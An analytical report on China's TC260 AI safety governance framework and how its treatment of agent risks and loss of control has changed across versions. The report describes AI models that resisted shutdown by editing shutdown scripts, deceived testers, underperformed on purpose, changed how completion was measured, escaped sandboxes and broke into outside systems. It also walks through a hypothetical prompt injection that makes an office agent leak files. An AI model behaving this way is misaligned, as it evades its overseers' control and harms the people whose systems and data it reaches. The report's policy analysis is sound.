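TC260 also became much more direct about work in version 2.0. The new entry, quoted in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), uses the vocabulary of Marxist economics. According to the entry, AI is changing "the forces and relations of production", capital, technology and data are becoming more important, and demand for traditional labour is falling markedly. Sheehan and Singer regard this as a clear advance on the "brief and ambiguous" reference in version 1.0. A separate entry keeps the older concern about views on employment, childbirth and education, in nearly the same words.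 Version 2.0 therefore treats the loss of work as an economic problem as well as a possible source of disorder.

Another derivative risk in version 2.0 is that the disorderly construction of computing facilities uses up electricity, land and water. This is slightly at odds with the entry on chip supply, where the danger is that China will have too little computing power, but the word "disorderly" suggests that the objection is only to wasteful building. TC260 also warned that people may come to depend emotionally on AI that behaves like a person, that reliance on AI could weaken independent learning and research, and that wider access to biological information creates ethical problems for science.

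Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote in a commentary on the CAC's website that the new section goes beyond familiar topics such as harmful content and "cognitive confrontation". According to Jiang, Wang saw the section as bringing social structures, scientific activity and humanity's long-term survival into AI safety governance. The section also takes TC260 further from its usual work, into subjects such as childbirth and the value of labour, in which cybersecurity engineers have no special expertise.

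Outside the new class, the main addition concerned open-weight models. Version 1.0 had warned in general terms that flaws in a foundation model could spread to models built on it. In version 2.0, TC260 explicitly applied this warning to open-weight models and added that they make it easier for criminals to train malicious models. Sheehan and Singer found the countermeasure unsatisfying because it was limited to better assessment of how flaws spread.

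### Version 3.0: inherent risks

TC260 revised its list of inherent risks again in version 3.0. The list now has 17 risks, up from 13 in version 1.0, under four headings: models, algorithms, data, and computing facilities with their operating environment.

The framework lists four risks under its heading for models. The first is false output, which TC260 attributes to a limit of the method, since a model uses finite data to approximate a complicated world and decisions based on statistics cannot be completely reliable. The second is unreliable safety mechanisms, where TC260 criticises both closed and open-weight releases. The company alone designs a closed model's safeguards, which outsiders have difficulty checking and users cannot adjust. Anyone can weaken or remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy. The other two risks are injection attacks,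 in which someone hides malicious instructions in a model's input, and behaviour that departs from what people intended, such as taking system permissions without authorisation.

Algorithms now have their own heading, but the three risks under it are old ones: poor explainability, bias and weak robustness. Separating algorithms from models makes the list tidier but probably doesn't help developers much, since the bias entry covers both design choices and poor training data, and the data heading lists bias again.

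The data heading grew most, from four entries to seven. One new entry concerns synthetic data, which is artificially generated training material. If too much of it enters the training set unnoticed, a model can represent reality less accurately, lose rare information and amplify earlier errors. Another concerns models that give inaccurate or incomplete information about a person, which TC260 treats as harm to that person's rights. The heading also includes an entry on training data of unclear origin, in which the committee considers whether the source was lawful but does not name intellectual property. Version 1.0 had mentioned intellectual property under both models and data.

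TC260 also broadened what it counts as data poisoning. In version 1.0, the term covered tampering with training data. In version 3.0, it also covers attacks on a model already in use, in which the attacker alters the documents, web pages or stored memories that the model draws on. This matters because a modern agent gets much of the information it needs for a task from such sources rather than from its training.

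The heading for computing facilities covers weaknesses in chips, scheduling platforms and networks, and in the software components that connect to them. Those components now include the skills, plug-ins and interfaces that agents use. The last entry under the heading covers foreign export controls. Its current wording adds "services" to the chips, software and tools that other countries might cut off. TC260 does not explain the addition, which could refer to cloud computing or to access to foreign models.

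### Version 3.0: agents and robots

The application risks in version 3.0 begin with two new headings, one for agents and one for embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical body such as a robot or a vehicle. In version 1.0, TC260 grouped application risks by where the harm occurred. The new headings group them by type of product, so the maker of a warehouse robot can find most of the relevant risks in one place.

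TC260 lists four kinds of agent risk:

- **Identity and permissions:** someone steals an agent's credentials or impersonates it, or its owner gives it too much access, and it then uses tools or opens files that it should not.
- **Reasoning and planning:** the agent misunderstands its instructions, strays from the task or comes to pursue a goal that an attacker has substituted.
- **Tool use:** an attacker takes over or poisons a tool, or the agent acts on false data that a tool returns.
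- **Memory:** the agent stores things it should not, remembers them wrongly, or has its memory corrupted or stolen.

Embodied AI also has four entries. The first is that poor light, a blocked view or a deliberately false signal can distort a machine's perception. The second is that errors in its model or faults in its hardware can injure people, for example in a factory or an operating theatre. The third covers close contact with people in care and companionship. A humanlike design can encourage emotional dependence or manipulation, a robot may violate someone's bodily boundaries, and it may be unclear who is responsible for an accident. The fourth covers groups of machines, such as warehouse robots or connected vehicles, in which one failure can spread through the whole system.

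Wen told CCTV News that these products are treated separately because what agents do in cyberspace can now affect the physical world. In the earlier internet age, he said, people mostly projected things from the physical world into cyberspace. His argument is strongest for robots and weaker for agents that only handle documents, though these can still lose money by paying the wrong bill.

The agent entries also reflect developments in the technology over the previous year. In the preface, TC260 points to better long-range planning, longer memory and new products such as phones with built-in agents, and describes a move from "answering questions" to "performing tasks". Agents are the only kind of product with their own appendix, which covers managing their risks and runs to nine pages, nearly as many as the whole chapter on risks.

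The next heading covers AI's effects on cybersecurity, including cheaper attacks and agents that start attacks unprompted. It comes right after agents and robots, which suggests that the framework lists the newest problems first.

### Where six risks sit in each version

Some risks have moved to a different class, but most older ones appear to have stayed in the same class in version 2.0, judging by SESEC's account of that version and Wang's description of harmful content and cognitive confrontation as familiar topics.

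| Risk | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False output | Inherent: models and algorithms | Apparently still inherent | Inherent: models |
| Illegal content | Application: cyberspace; also inherent, through bad training data | Apparently still application, at least in part | Inherent, at least in part: attacks on models and bad training data |
| Cognitive warfare | Application: cognition | Apparently still application | Not an inherent risk; as malicious use it would count as application |
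| Chip supply cut-off | Inherent: AI systems | Apparently still inherent | Inherent: computing facilities |
| Job loss | Application: ethics, but only as changing views on employment | Derivative | Would count as derivative, as an effect on the structure of society |
| AI escaping control | Application: ethics | Derivative | Derivative, with related entries in the other two classes |

TC260's largest reclassifications in version 2.0 were of jobs and loss of control, which it took out of the application class. Reclassifying a risk affects who is supposed to act on it, though it need not change the risk's importance. Companies that offer and use AI services are largely responsible for handling application risks, but few companies could do much about the national demand for labour.

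### An office agent that leaks files

Suppose a company gives an agent access to its shared files and e-mail and asks it to answer questions from suppliers. An attacker sends the company a product brochure with a hidden instruction to collect staff records and e-mail them to an outside address. The brochure goes into the document store the agent consults.

Version 3.0 classifies the altered document store as data poisoning and the hidden instruction as an injection attack on the model, both of which are inherent risks. When the agent reads the brochure and adopts the attacker's goal, the framework classifies this as an application risk, under reasoning and planning.

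The agent then opens the staff records, which it does not need for its work. If the company had given it access to everything, TC260 would call this excessive authorisation, another application risk. If instead the company had set proper limits and the agent found a way around them to finish its task, this would come under the inherent risk of models that depart from intended behaviour. Someone who saw only the open files would need the agent's logs to tell which had happened.

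Finally, the agent sends the records out, which is an unauthorised, sensitive operation and therefore another permission risk. If the agent has also saved the hidden instruction in its long-term memory, the company has a memory risk as well, and deleting the brochure alone will not prevent a second leak.

Several parties could have stopped the leak. The model's developer could have made it better at ignoring instructions in documents, the agent's supplier could have required human approval for sending files outside the company, and the company could have restricted the agent's access. Version 1.0 already stated that AI systems should not provide services beyond their preset scope and that a data safeguard should control the output of sensitive personal information. But Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology support centre, told CCTV News that China still lacked adequate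 routine testing for contaminated training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of safety guardrails.

The example also shows why agents needed their own entries. In version 1.0, the entry on workplace leaks concerned staff who typed confidential information into an AI service, but here no employee has been careless with the files. Version 1.0 also covered malicious attacks that cause data leaks, but it had no entry for an agent with too much access. The closest it came to covering an agent that exceeds its authority was the distant prospect of AI that seizes external resources.

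### Risks that fit several classes

The leak falls under two classes and at least four entries, and many other risks also appear in more than one place. Version 1.0 listed discrimination as a flaw in algorithms, as harmful content and as a social effect. Version 2.0 listed emotional dependence as a derivative risk, and version 3.0 also lists it as a danger of humanlike robots.

Overlap between classes can be useful. TC260 wants developers, service providers and users each to know their responsibilities, and one harm often requires action from all of them. If a recruitment tool is biased, for example, its developer may need to improve the training data and the employer may need to add a human check. If TC260 put each harm in only one class, one of them could conclude that someone else was responsible.

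The number of entries on a topic is a poor measure of how much it worries TC260. Agents have four entries and false output has one, but this may only be because the drafters divided the subject of agents more finely. For the same reason, the growth of the list from 26 risks to "nearly thirty" in version 2.0 does not measure how much more worried officials became.

In the paper *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究*, Jia Kun, Zhang Yuxin and colleagues (2026) call current ways of classifying and grading the risks of large language models fragmented. They use only two classes: inherent risks, which come from a model's internal complexity, and application risks, which come from its interaction with the outside world. Both classes describe causes, which is an advantage over TC260's scheme. TC260's third class mostly describes how far the effects reach, which is one reason its classes overlap. But two classes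 would again leave no obvious place for jobs lost to AI that works as intended. That is a smaller problem for a paper about the security of language models than for a national framework.

### A list without likelihoods

TC260 does not say how likely any of these risks is or how many people it might harm. It lists false output, which chatbot users see all the time, in the same format as the theft of a model's parameters, which most users will never notice.

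There are decent reasons not to give each risk a single figure. Agents and humanlike robots are too new for good statistics, and one year's figure could mislead people the next. The same flaw may also be trivial in a game and deadly in a hospital, so an average across all uses would not help either much. TC260 leaves severity to a separate procedure, risk grading, which looks at where an application works, how capable it is and how widely people use it. In version 3.0 it also added boxes that describe reported incidents and test results for some of the newer dangers. These at least let readers distinguish what has already happened from what experts only expect.

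Still, rough scores are possible. Jia and colleagues break down real security cases with the help of AI and human experts, then score the risks using a modified version of DREAD, a software security method based on factors such as the damage an attack could do and how easily someone could repeat it. The result is a map of high, medium and low risks for language models. These scores depend on expert judgement and are not measured frequencies. But TC260 could publish something similar, which would help a small company that can afford only three or four safeguards decide where to start.

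### Export controls among technical flaws

The supply chain entry fits the definition of inherent risk poorly. TC260 defines inherent risks as defects or weak points in the technology. A foreign government's decision to stop selling chips is neither, and a developer cannot correct it by improving the model. The entry also describes "certain countries" as maliciously blocking the global supply chain, while the wrongdoers in the rest of version 3.0's list of inherent risks are unnamed attackers.

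The placement makes more sense from an engineer's point of view. If a hospital's diagnostic system stops working because a chip cannot be replaced, the immediate problem is the same whether the cause is a factory fire or an export ban. Supply chains are a normal part of cybersecurity work, and the matching countermeasure in version 1.0 was ordinary. TC260 told companies to consider the security of their chips, software, tools, computing infrastructure and data sources, and to track and repair flaws in them.

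This advice helps a company with a faulty component more than one that cannot buy the component at all. The second company needs stockpiles, domestic suppliers or a change of policy abroad, and the last two depend largely on governments. A separate class for supply risks would have been clearer. By putting them among the inherent risks, TC260 presents dependence on foreign technology as a weakness of AI systems themselves and makes China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips part of AI safety.

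## Whether and how loss of control appears

Loss of control over AI appears in all three versions of TC260's framework, and the committee has given it more weight each time. In version 1.0 it was the last entry on the list of risks. In version 2.0 TC260 also made preventing it a governing principle. In version 3.0 the committee added a warning about AI that improves itself and a description of models that refused to shut down, misled their testers or broke into outside systems. The meaning has also shifted. The 2024 entry describes a future machine that competes with humans for power, while the 2026 principle mainly concerns agents that overstep their limits today.

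### Four meanings of one word

The Chinese word for loss of control is *shikong* (失控). Chinese literature has no established definition of the word for AI, according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a study by the legal scholar Li Qiang (not China's premier) from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University. The study therefore starts from ordinary usage and a passage in version 2.0 of the framework. It proposes that an AI system is out of control if it fails to pursue the objectives people intended, or if people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene.

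This definition is very broad because meeting either condition is enough. A chatbot that invents a court case meets the first, even though its user can close the window, and a system that nobody can stop meets the second, even if it is still doing what its makers wanted. The frightening scenarios usually meet both.

Chinese official texts use the word for at least four different problems:

| Meaning | Example | What has gone wrong |
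|---|---|---|
| A system malfunctions | Version 1.0 lists loss of control next to poor performance and outages, as a result of improper use or attack | A machine, such as a self-driving car, has failed |
| A model or agent acts outside its instructions | The CAC's joint guidelines on agents of May 2026 warn of "operational loss of control" | The system works, but does something nobody authorised |
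| AI escapes human control altogether | Versions 1.0 and 2.0 describe AI that copies itself and seeks power | People can no longer direct or stop the system |
| Dangerous knowledge spreads | Version 2.0 warns of "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles | Weapons controls have failed, though the AI may work as designed |

In the last case, a terrorist might have perfect control of the model. Version 3.0 also uses *shikong* in an ordinary sense, for a single warehouse robot that goes wrong and disrupts the others. Anyone who counts how often the word occurs in a Chinese document will therefore overestimate the level of concern about rogue AI.

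The word "control" is itself hard to define, and Tsinghua CISS suggests borrowing two tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it finances, trains or equips the group and also helps to organise or plan its operations. "Effective control" is stricter and requires proof that the state directly ordered the particular act. By analogy, a company that trains an AI agent, gives it tools and sets its task would have overall control of the agent. If the agent then broke into a website on its own initiative, the company would not have had effective control of the break-in. A demand that AI stay under human control is therefore fairly easy to meet if it means overall control, but very hard to meet if it means effective control.

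### From the last entry to a governing principle

In version 1.0, TC260 listed uncontrollable AI last of three ethical risks, after discrimination and disruption of the social order. The committee warned that AI might acquire outside resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans. The English text says "there is a risk" of this. The Chinese text seems more cautious, since The Straits Times reports that the possibility "could not be ruled out". The one-sentence entry does not explain why AI would seek power.

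In version 2.0, TC260 added to the scenario, under a new heading that put self-awareness first, that AI might undergo "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence" before it begins to gather resources and copy itself. Such a leap could leave regulators no time to respond, whereas they can address gradual progress in a new version of the framework each September.

The more important change was a new principle, "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control". In it, TC260 called for strict prevention of uncontrolled risks that could threaten "the survival and development of humanity", and for AI to remain under human control at all times. Wang Yingchun wrote in his commentary on the CAC's website that the aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. China Daily quotes him as calling this a "major leap" in governance logic. A later expert commentary on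 the same website referred to a possible scenario of "AI breaking loose", according to The Straits Times. The CAC did not write these commentaries, but it chose to publish them.

Version 2.0 also introduced fundamental principles for trustworthy AI in an appendix. TC260 wanted them to cover technical safeguards, "value alignment" (training a model to act in line with human values) and cooperation in governance, and to become the basis of an international consensus. They are still in version 3.0, where they take up about two pages of the Chinese text, far fewer than the appendix on agents.

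Another measure in version 2.0 asked developers to test regularly whether a model might pose a risk of loss of control. The English version in Tsinghua CISS's glossary says developers "will be required" to do this, but the Chinese sentence contains no word for an obligation, and the framework could not impose one.

For version 3.0, TC260 kept the title of the principle and rewrote most of the text. The text now begins with a call to prevent prominent risks "such as agents' behaviour getting out of control". It no longer mentions human survival, which has moved to the first principle, or value alignment, though poor alignment is now listed among the risks of models. Catastrophic risk has moved to the general aims. So the committee still addresses the larger worry, but it now applies the phrase "loss of control" to a problem that companies already face and can act on.

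The larger worry is clearest in the preface. TC260 writes that AI is already showing signs of accelerating its own progress through recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which is then better at building AI. It adds that whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed what people can foresee and control "needs attention and vigilance". Version 2.0 mentioned a leap in intelligence without giving a mechanism, whereas Version 3.0 gives one and describes it as under way.

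This is a fair description of September 2026 if "signs" is taken in a weak sense. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recursive self-improvement had begun to appear across the industry. OpenAI said that fully autonomous self-improvement had not yet happened, and that nobody should pursue it unless it could be done safely. Both statements appear in 张 (2026), *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？*, an article on self-improving AI. A Chinese science news site carried it nine days after version 3.0 came out.

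The other new passage covers behaviour that departs from what people intended. TC260 warns that, to complete a task, a model may break rules, take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around safeguards. It may also deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. In 2024 the committee described acquiring outside resources as something AI might do in the future. Two years later it lists this as a defect of models, in the same group as false output.

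### The cases in the box

TC260 supports this entry with a box on "unexpected autonomous behaviour", based on what it calls industry reports. Some models refused a user's instruction to shut down and altered or disabled the shutdown script to continue their task. Others recognised that they were being tested and, to get a more favourable result, deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. In other cases, models seeking better test scores exploited flaws in their environment, escaped their isolation and broke into real systems outside.

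The committee names no company, model or date, but the last description closely matches the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *当AI开始“越界”，国际社会如何扎紧安全藩篱*, Guangming Daily reporter 曹 (2026) recounts how OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape a sandbox, or isolated test environment, and then entered the platform's systems. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the incident, concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation, which fits TC260's reference to test scores.

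TC260 very probably had the break-in in mind, but it may have meant other cases too. 曹 also reports that three Anthropic models accessed other organisations' systems without permission during tests, and that a Meta model altered the internal environment of a company's system. TC260 mentions configuration flaws as well as software flaws, and writes as if this had happened more than once, so its sentence seems to summarise several incidents from the same summer.

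All of these models were American, so TC260 could easily have criticised foreign companies, but it did not. The minister of state security, Chen, had named two American models the day before. The committee may have held back for diplomatic reasons, but Chinese models have similar problems. The Straits Times reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute in August.

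The box records that such behaviour has occurred, but not how often. The British institute's report of 4 August, which 曹 summarises, is a better source for that. The institute found unauthorised autonomous behaviour in ten of 122 test runs with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, with 19 separate violations. In the worst case, a model tried to trick the maintainer of a software project into accepting malicious code. About one run in twelve is a high rate for behaviour of this kind, but it cannot be applied to ordinary use.

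In Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026), Hu Naying, who helps run the safety governance department at CAICT's AI institute, notes that some of the evaluations were run with the safeguards that protect public products switched off. She also separates the incidents by how much harm they could do, since looking up published test answers is much less serious than breaking into a working system. But CAICT ran its own tests and found that some leading models exceeded their authority and attacked real systems under certain conditions. The Chinese state's technical advisers are therefore not relying only on American and British accounts.

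At the end of the box, TC260 writes that as models become more autonomous, safety constraints may fail and models may evade human intervention. This would make AI systems harder to control and interrupt, and the results of safety tests harder to trust. The concern is close to the one in the old entry on uncontrollable AI, but the passage does not mention self-awareness.

### Xi's speech of July 2026

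Chinese leaders had spoken about control of AI well before the incidents. Under the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, developers should ensure that AI always remains under human control. In January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that unrestrained competition in AI was a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* also quotes his comparison with highway driving, where nobody can accelerate confidently unless the brakes work. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference that humans should always control AI.

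Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Zheng Nanning, the Politburo's lecturer that April, warned at the same conference that recursive self-improvement could lead to loss of control. His warning shows that a specialist from an older branch of the field can share current concerns, but it is not evidence of what he told the Politburo.

Xi's speech at the 2026 conference, on 17 July, was mostly about development and international cooperation. He announced 5,000 training places for developing countries and praised China's smart-device industry. Risk was the second of his four main points. In the official English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he calls AI "a trusted tool for humanity" and asks countries to take its "inherent and secondary risks" seriously. He then repeats his 2025 call for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, all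 meant to prevent abuse and malicious use and keep AI always under human control.

Xi returned to the subject in his closing passage. In the Chinese text, he said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly countries must improve their measures to prevent loss of control (*shikong*). He did not suggest in this passage that AI should advance more slowly. Earlier in the speech, he compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily.

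Xi did not describe how loss of control might happen. He did not mention extinction, self-replication, or models that deceive their testers. The Hugging Face break-in became public only later that month, so he could not have been responding to it.

TC260 copied several passages of the speech into version 3.0 two months later:

| Xi in July 2026 | TC260 in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Build systems of law, monitoring, early warning and emergency response; prevent abuse; keep AI always under human control | The same words, as the second half of the principle on loss of control |
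| Coordinate strategies, rules and technical standards, and form a global governance framework soon | The same words, in the principle on international cooperation |
| AI innovation is in an "unprecedented period" that brings great opportunities and challenges to governance | The same words, as the opening of the preface |
| Four "questions posed by our times", starting with how to get along with thinking machines | The preface presents the framework as part of the search for answers |

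Earlier documents also influenced Xi's speech. His "inherent and secondary risks" are two of TC260's three classes, and the committee had used both terms before he did. The demand for constant human control appeared in the 2023 initiative and again in the September 2025 principle on loss of control, ten months before the speech. Xi's speechwriters evidently used vocabulary that officials and technical advisers already shared, and the speech added his authority to it.

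The copied passages are weak evidence of what the drafters think, because a Chinese committee is unlikely to leave out the general secretary's words on its own subject. The passages with no counterpart in the speech are better evidence, because nobody had to include them to please Xi. They are more alarming than anything he said, and include the warning about recursive self-improvement, the entry on deceptive models, the box and the call for agreed rules on catastrophic risk.

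### Whether China shares the concern of Western safety researchers

Some Western observers now believe that Chinese experts and officials have much the same fears as AI safety researchers in the West. The introduction to *Chinese AI*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Brian Tse of Concordia AI, supports this view by citing national standards that address catastrophic risks, including loss of control, and a growing number of Chinese safety researchers grappling with "the same safety concerns we are".

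There is good evidence of concern about loss of control among scientists. In July 2025 leading Chinese and foreign scientists signed the "Shanghai Consensus", which called for red lines in AI development and research into systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI reports that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton discussed safety privately with Chinese officials. In February 2026 CAICT expanded its safety benchmark to test for deception, self-awareness and loss of control, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

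For the political leadership, the evidence is more mixed. Channel NewsAsia ran an article under the same headline as The Straits Times, with a summary that contrasted an American debate about threats to humanity with Chinese policymakers who mostly see AI as powerful but governable. That is a fair description of Xi's speech but less true of TC260's preface, which leaves open whether people will be able to keep up. Chinese state media have also rejected the slowdown in AI development that some in the West propose. The Straits Times reported that Global Times, a Party-owned newspaper, had attacked Anthropic's calls for one as a "Cold War" tactic.

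The phrase "safe, reliable, and controllable" is weak evidence of a shared concern about loss of control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* takes its use in a 2025 essay on national security to suggest such concern. This is possible, but Chinese leaders were already using the phrase in 2018, and "controllable" can also refer to technology that foreigners cannot cut off, as in Xi's call for an "autonomously controllable" AI system. The explicit passages in the framework are much stronger evidence, so there is no need to rely on the slogan.

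### Causes of loss of control

Many Western safety researchers worry most about misaligned goals. They argue that a capable system pursuing almost any goal has reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both help it succeed. The system does not have to be conscious or hostile. If this is right, developers need ways to give models the right goals and to check that the models have them.

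Versions 1.0 and 2.0 describe the outcome of this argument but leave out the reasoning. TC260 mentions resources, self-replication and power, and adds self-awareness, which the Western argument does not need. The 2.0 entry can give the impression that danger begins when a machine becomes self-aware. A developer who believed that might look for signs of consciousness and miss an unconscious agent that is disabling its shutdown script.

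In version 3.0, TC260 comes much closer to a causal account. The entry on unexpected behaviour begins "to complete a task or goal", so the model breaks rules because doing so helps it complete that task or goal. According to a neighbouring entry, a model will fail to internalise safety rules if developers do not align it well enough during training. Together the two entries contain most of the Western argument about misaligned goals, but TC260 presents them as separate defects.

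Chinese technical experts state the cause more directly. In Xinhua, Hu writes that a model may exploit loopholes to appear successful if training and evaluation put too much emphasis on completing tasks and too little on how it completes them. Ma Xingjun, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, has seen this in his own work on recursive self-improvement. He told Zhang that a system would report that it had finished a task, and he would then discover that it had changed how completion was measured. A white paper on agents, quoted by Tsinghua CISS, lists "objective-function misalignment", a mismatch between the goal a system has been given and what people want from it, as one cause of behavioural loss of control.

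The idea of misaligned goals is well known in China, and the framework included it by 2026. Xi did not mention it in his July speech, but few heads of state discuss AI in such technical terms.

### Chinese scholars on how serious the danger is

Chinese scholars disagree about how much weight to give the worst outcomes. A report co-led by Zeng Yi, a prominent Chinese AI researcher, warns of risks to "even human survival", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The same newsletter describes a report in which a major state-linked think tank accepts that artificial general intelligence could escape control but makes this a medium-to-low priority for governance because it considers this unlikely in the near term. The report predates the incidents of summer 2026, and the think tank might now rank the risk higher.

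Ma, one of the more sceptical, told Zhang that AI is still essentially a tool and that talk of an AI apocalypse is exaggerated. But he also said that people have fewer and fewer chances to intervene in what AI does, and that reports and code from advanced systems can be too long for anyone to check. People then have to ask the AI itself, without knowing whether to trust the answer. Ma's team studies rare escapes by agents. He thinks it is worth spending heavily to find the one case in ten thousand that usually stays hidden, because its consequences could be severe.

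Hu is similarly cautious, writing in Xinhua that the incidents do not prove that AI is generally out of control, let alone conscious. A model can behave deceptively and cause real harm without having human intentions. Shao Pengming of Shenzhen Technology University told Cao that the important development was that AI had become able to carry out a long chain of actions by itself, from finding a weakness to moving through a network, rather than a sudden loss of control. Safety systems had meanwhile fallen behind, he said.

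In *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025), Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, asks readers to imagine an AI "Chernobyl accident". He argues that ordinary risk management gives too little weight to who creates a risk and how it affects later generations. His proposals include safety thresholds, worst-case planning and fault-tolerant backup systems. The metaphor suits accidents caused by bad design and poor management better than it suits a machine that seeks power, since the Chernobyl reactor had no goals. The paper still shows that discussing AI catastrophe is acceptable at the Central Party School.

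The think tank and Weng disagree mainly about whether low probability is a good reason to wait. The think tank gives loss of control a lower priority because it is unlikely soon, while Weng would prepare for a disaster because it might be irreversible. Weng has the better argument for measures that are cheap or slow to build, such as backup systems and testing methods, which will be useless if they arrive after the event. The think tank's approach makes more sense for expensive measures that would take staff and money away from work on fraud or data leaks.

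### Whose control "human control" means

A suspicious reader could take "human control" as a euphemism for control by the Communist Party. The Party leads every institution that would exercise this control and puts political security first in its security doctrine. TC260 also uses "alignment" in a broader sense than many Western researchers do. In version 3.0, it warns that false or biased training data can disturb the alignment of a model's values and even lead the model to produce illegal information, a category that in China includes political speech.

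The passages on loss of control concern more than the Party's power over AI. The Chinese phrase uses the word for humankind (人类), and the opposing side is always a machine. A model that edits its own shutdown script is a problem for any operator, whatever their politics. Under the agent guidelines of May 2026, users should keep final authority over an agent's autonomous decisions, The Straits Times reports. If the CAC and its partners had wanted only to secure the Party's power over AI, they would have had little reason to give users this authority.

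TC260 does not say which humans should be in control, or what should happen when they disagree. In the framework's sense, a surveillance system that always obeys the police is under human control, as is a censorship filter that works perfectly. The principle protects people from machines but not from other people who use machines against them. Western research on loss of control often has the same gap, but in a one-party state fewer courts and newspapers can check such misuse.

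### Whether the measures fit the danger

The measures are best suited to cases where an agent acts outside its instructions. Under the May 2026 guidelines, developers should improve their ability to discover improper behaviour by agents, intervene, block it and recover from it. A TC260 report on agents, summarised in Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, deals mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks and cascading failures. It also recommends limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene, and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one or two years.

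Hu's advice in Xinhua is more concrete. She writes that telling an agent in a prompt not to use the internet cannot replace cutting off its network access, and telling it to respect permissions cannot replace permission controls. She wants safeguards that work independently of the model, and human confirmation before an agent handles money, important data or factory equipment. She also wants developers to retest a system after a major update or when it receives new tools. Any of these measures could have made the incidents of 2026 less likely or less harmful.

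The measures for AI that escapes human control altogether are less substantial. In version 1.0, the technical measures under the heading that covered uncontrollable AI dealt with discrimination and emergency controls in key sectors. In version 2.0, TC260 added a call for an international consensus on loss of control, but according to the text in Tsinghua CISS, the first step under that heading was tighter control over the use of AI in nuclear, biological, chemical and missile work. This is a sensible way to prevent misuse by people, but it would do little about a system that acts on its own.

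The call for regular testing addresses the problem more directly, but as TC260's own box shows, a model that can recognise a test and hide its abilities could pass without being safe. Emergency response works only if people notice the problem in time and can still stop the system. Both measures could therefore fail against a very capable agent, even though they work against a clumsy one. No government or company has a reliable solution, so it would be unfair to count this as a specifically Chinese failure.

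The gap between the danger and the proposed remedy is widest for recursive self-improvement. TC260 warns in the preface to its framework that AI development could exceed human control, and calls for attention and vigilance. Slowing development until safety research catches up would go further, but it would conflict with the framework's commitment to put innovation first. Xiao Qian, a governance scholar at Tsinghua who reviewed the glossary study, told Cao that in the age of AI, failing to develop is the greatest insecurity. She added that development cannot last if people neglect safety, because a major accident could weaken public trust in AI products and services.

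## Weapons knowledge, cyberattack and open-weight models

In misuse, a model does what its user wants, such as telling a terrorist how to make a nerve agent, whereas in loss of control it does something nobody wanted. An off switch can stop a runaway agent, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the switch. To prevent misuse, TC260 relies on keeping dangerous knowledge out of models, limiting what services offer and tracing what people do with them. Most of these measures assume that a company still controls its model after release, but many of China's best models are open-weight.

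### Weapons knowledge

In version 1.0, TC260 listed weapons under application risks, in an entry on the misuse of "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military uses. The committee warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It did not distinguish among these weapons, although a chatbot's advice would probably help more with those that can be made in a small laboratory than with missiles, which require a factory. The same entry covers cyber weapons that automatically find and exploit software flaws.

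Version 2.0 is more specific about who might gain the knowledge and how. As quoted by Sheehan and Singer, it warns that "extremist groups and terrorists may be able to acquire relevant knowledge" through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers and so can use material outside its training data. Sheehan and Singer say the discussion may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern models inevitably absorb dual-use knowledge during training. They also cite an explainer by Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who wrote that version 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy, such as the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction.

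The remedy changed much less. One of version 2.0's countermeasures is to exclude sensitive data about these weapons from training, which TC260 had already asked for in version 1.0 in almost the same words. Excluding detailed weapons designs makes sense, but much of the chemistry and biology that a weapon maker needs is also in ordinary textbooks, and a model without it would be of little use to a pharmacist. Filtering the training data also does not stop a model from retrieving dangerous documents from outside sources, which is the route that version 2.0 describes.

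Version 1.0 also recommends that providers remove features that people might abuse, and that they get better at tracing the end use of AI systems, to prevent uses such as the manufacture of weapons of mass destruction. Both measures suit a company that runs a model on its own servers, where it can see suspicious requests and close accounts.

The preface and principles of version 3.0 do not mention nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. This is only weak evidence that the committee changed its mind, since the preface is mostly about the past year's developments and the warning about weapons was already two years old. An entry on data handling in TC260's new list states that knowledge and sensitive information from the training data remain hidden in a model's parameters, and that leading questions or attacks may draw them out if the model has not "forgotten" them. The entry is about leaks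 of data and personal information, but weapons knowledge that got past a training filter could leak in the same way.

The wording in versions 1.0 and 2.0 covers amateurs, extremists and terrorists, but not states that use AI in their own weapons. Chinese diplomats raise that problem elsewhere. In September 2026, Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative to the United Nations, urged governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid strategic miscalculation and an arms race, according to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

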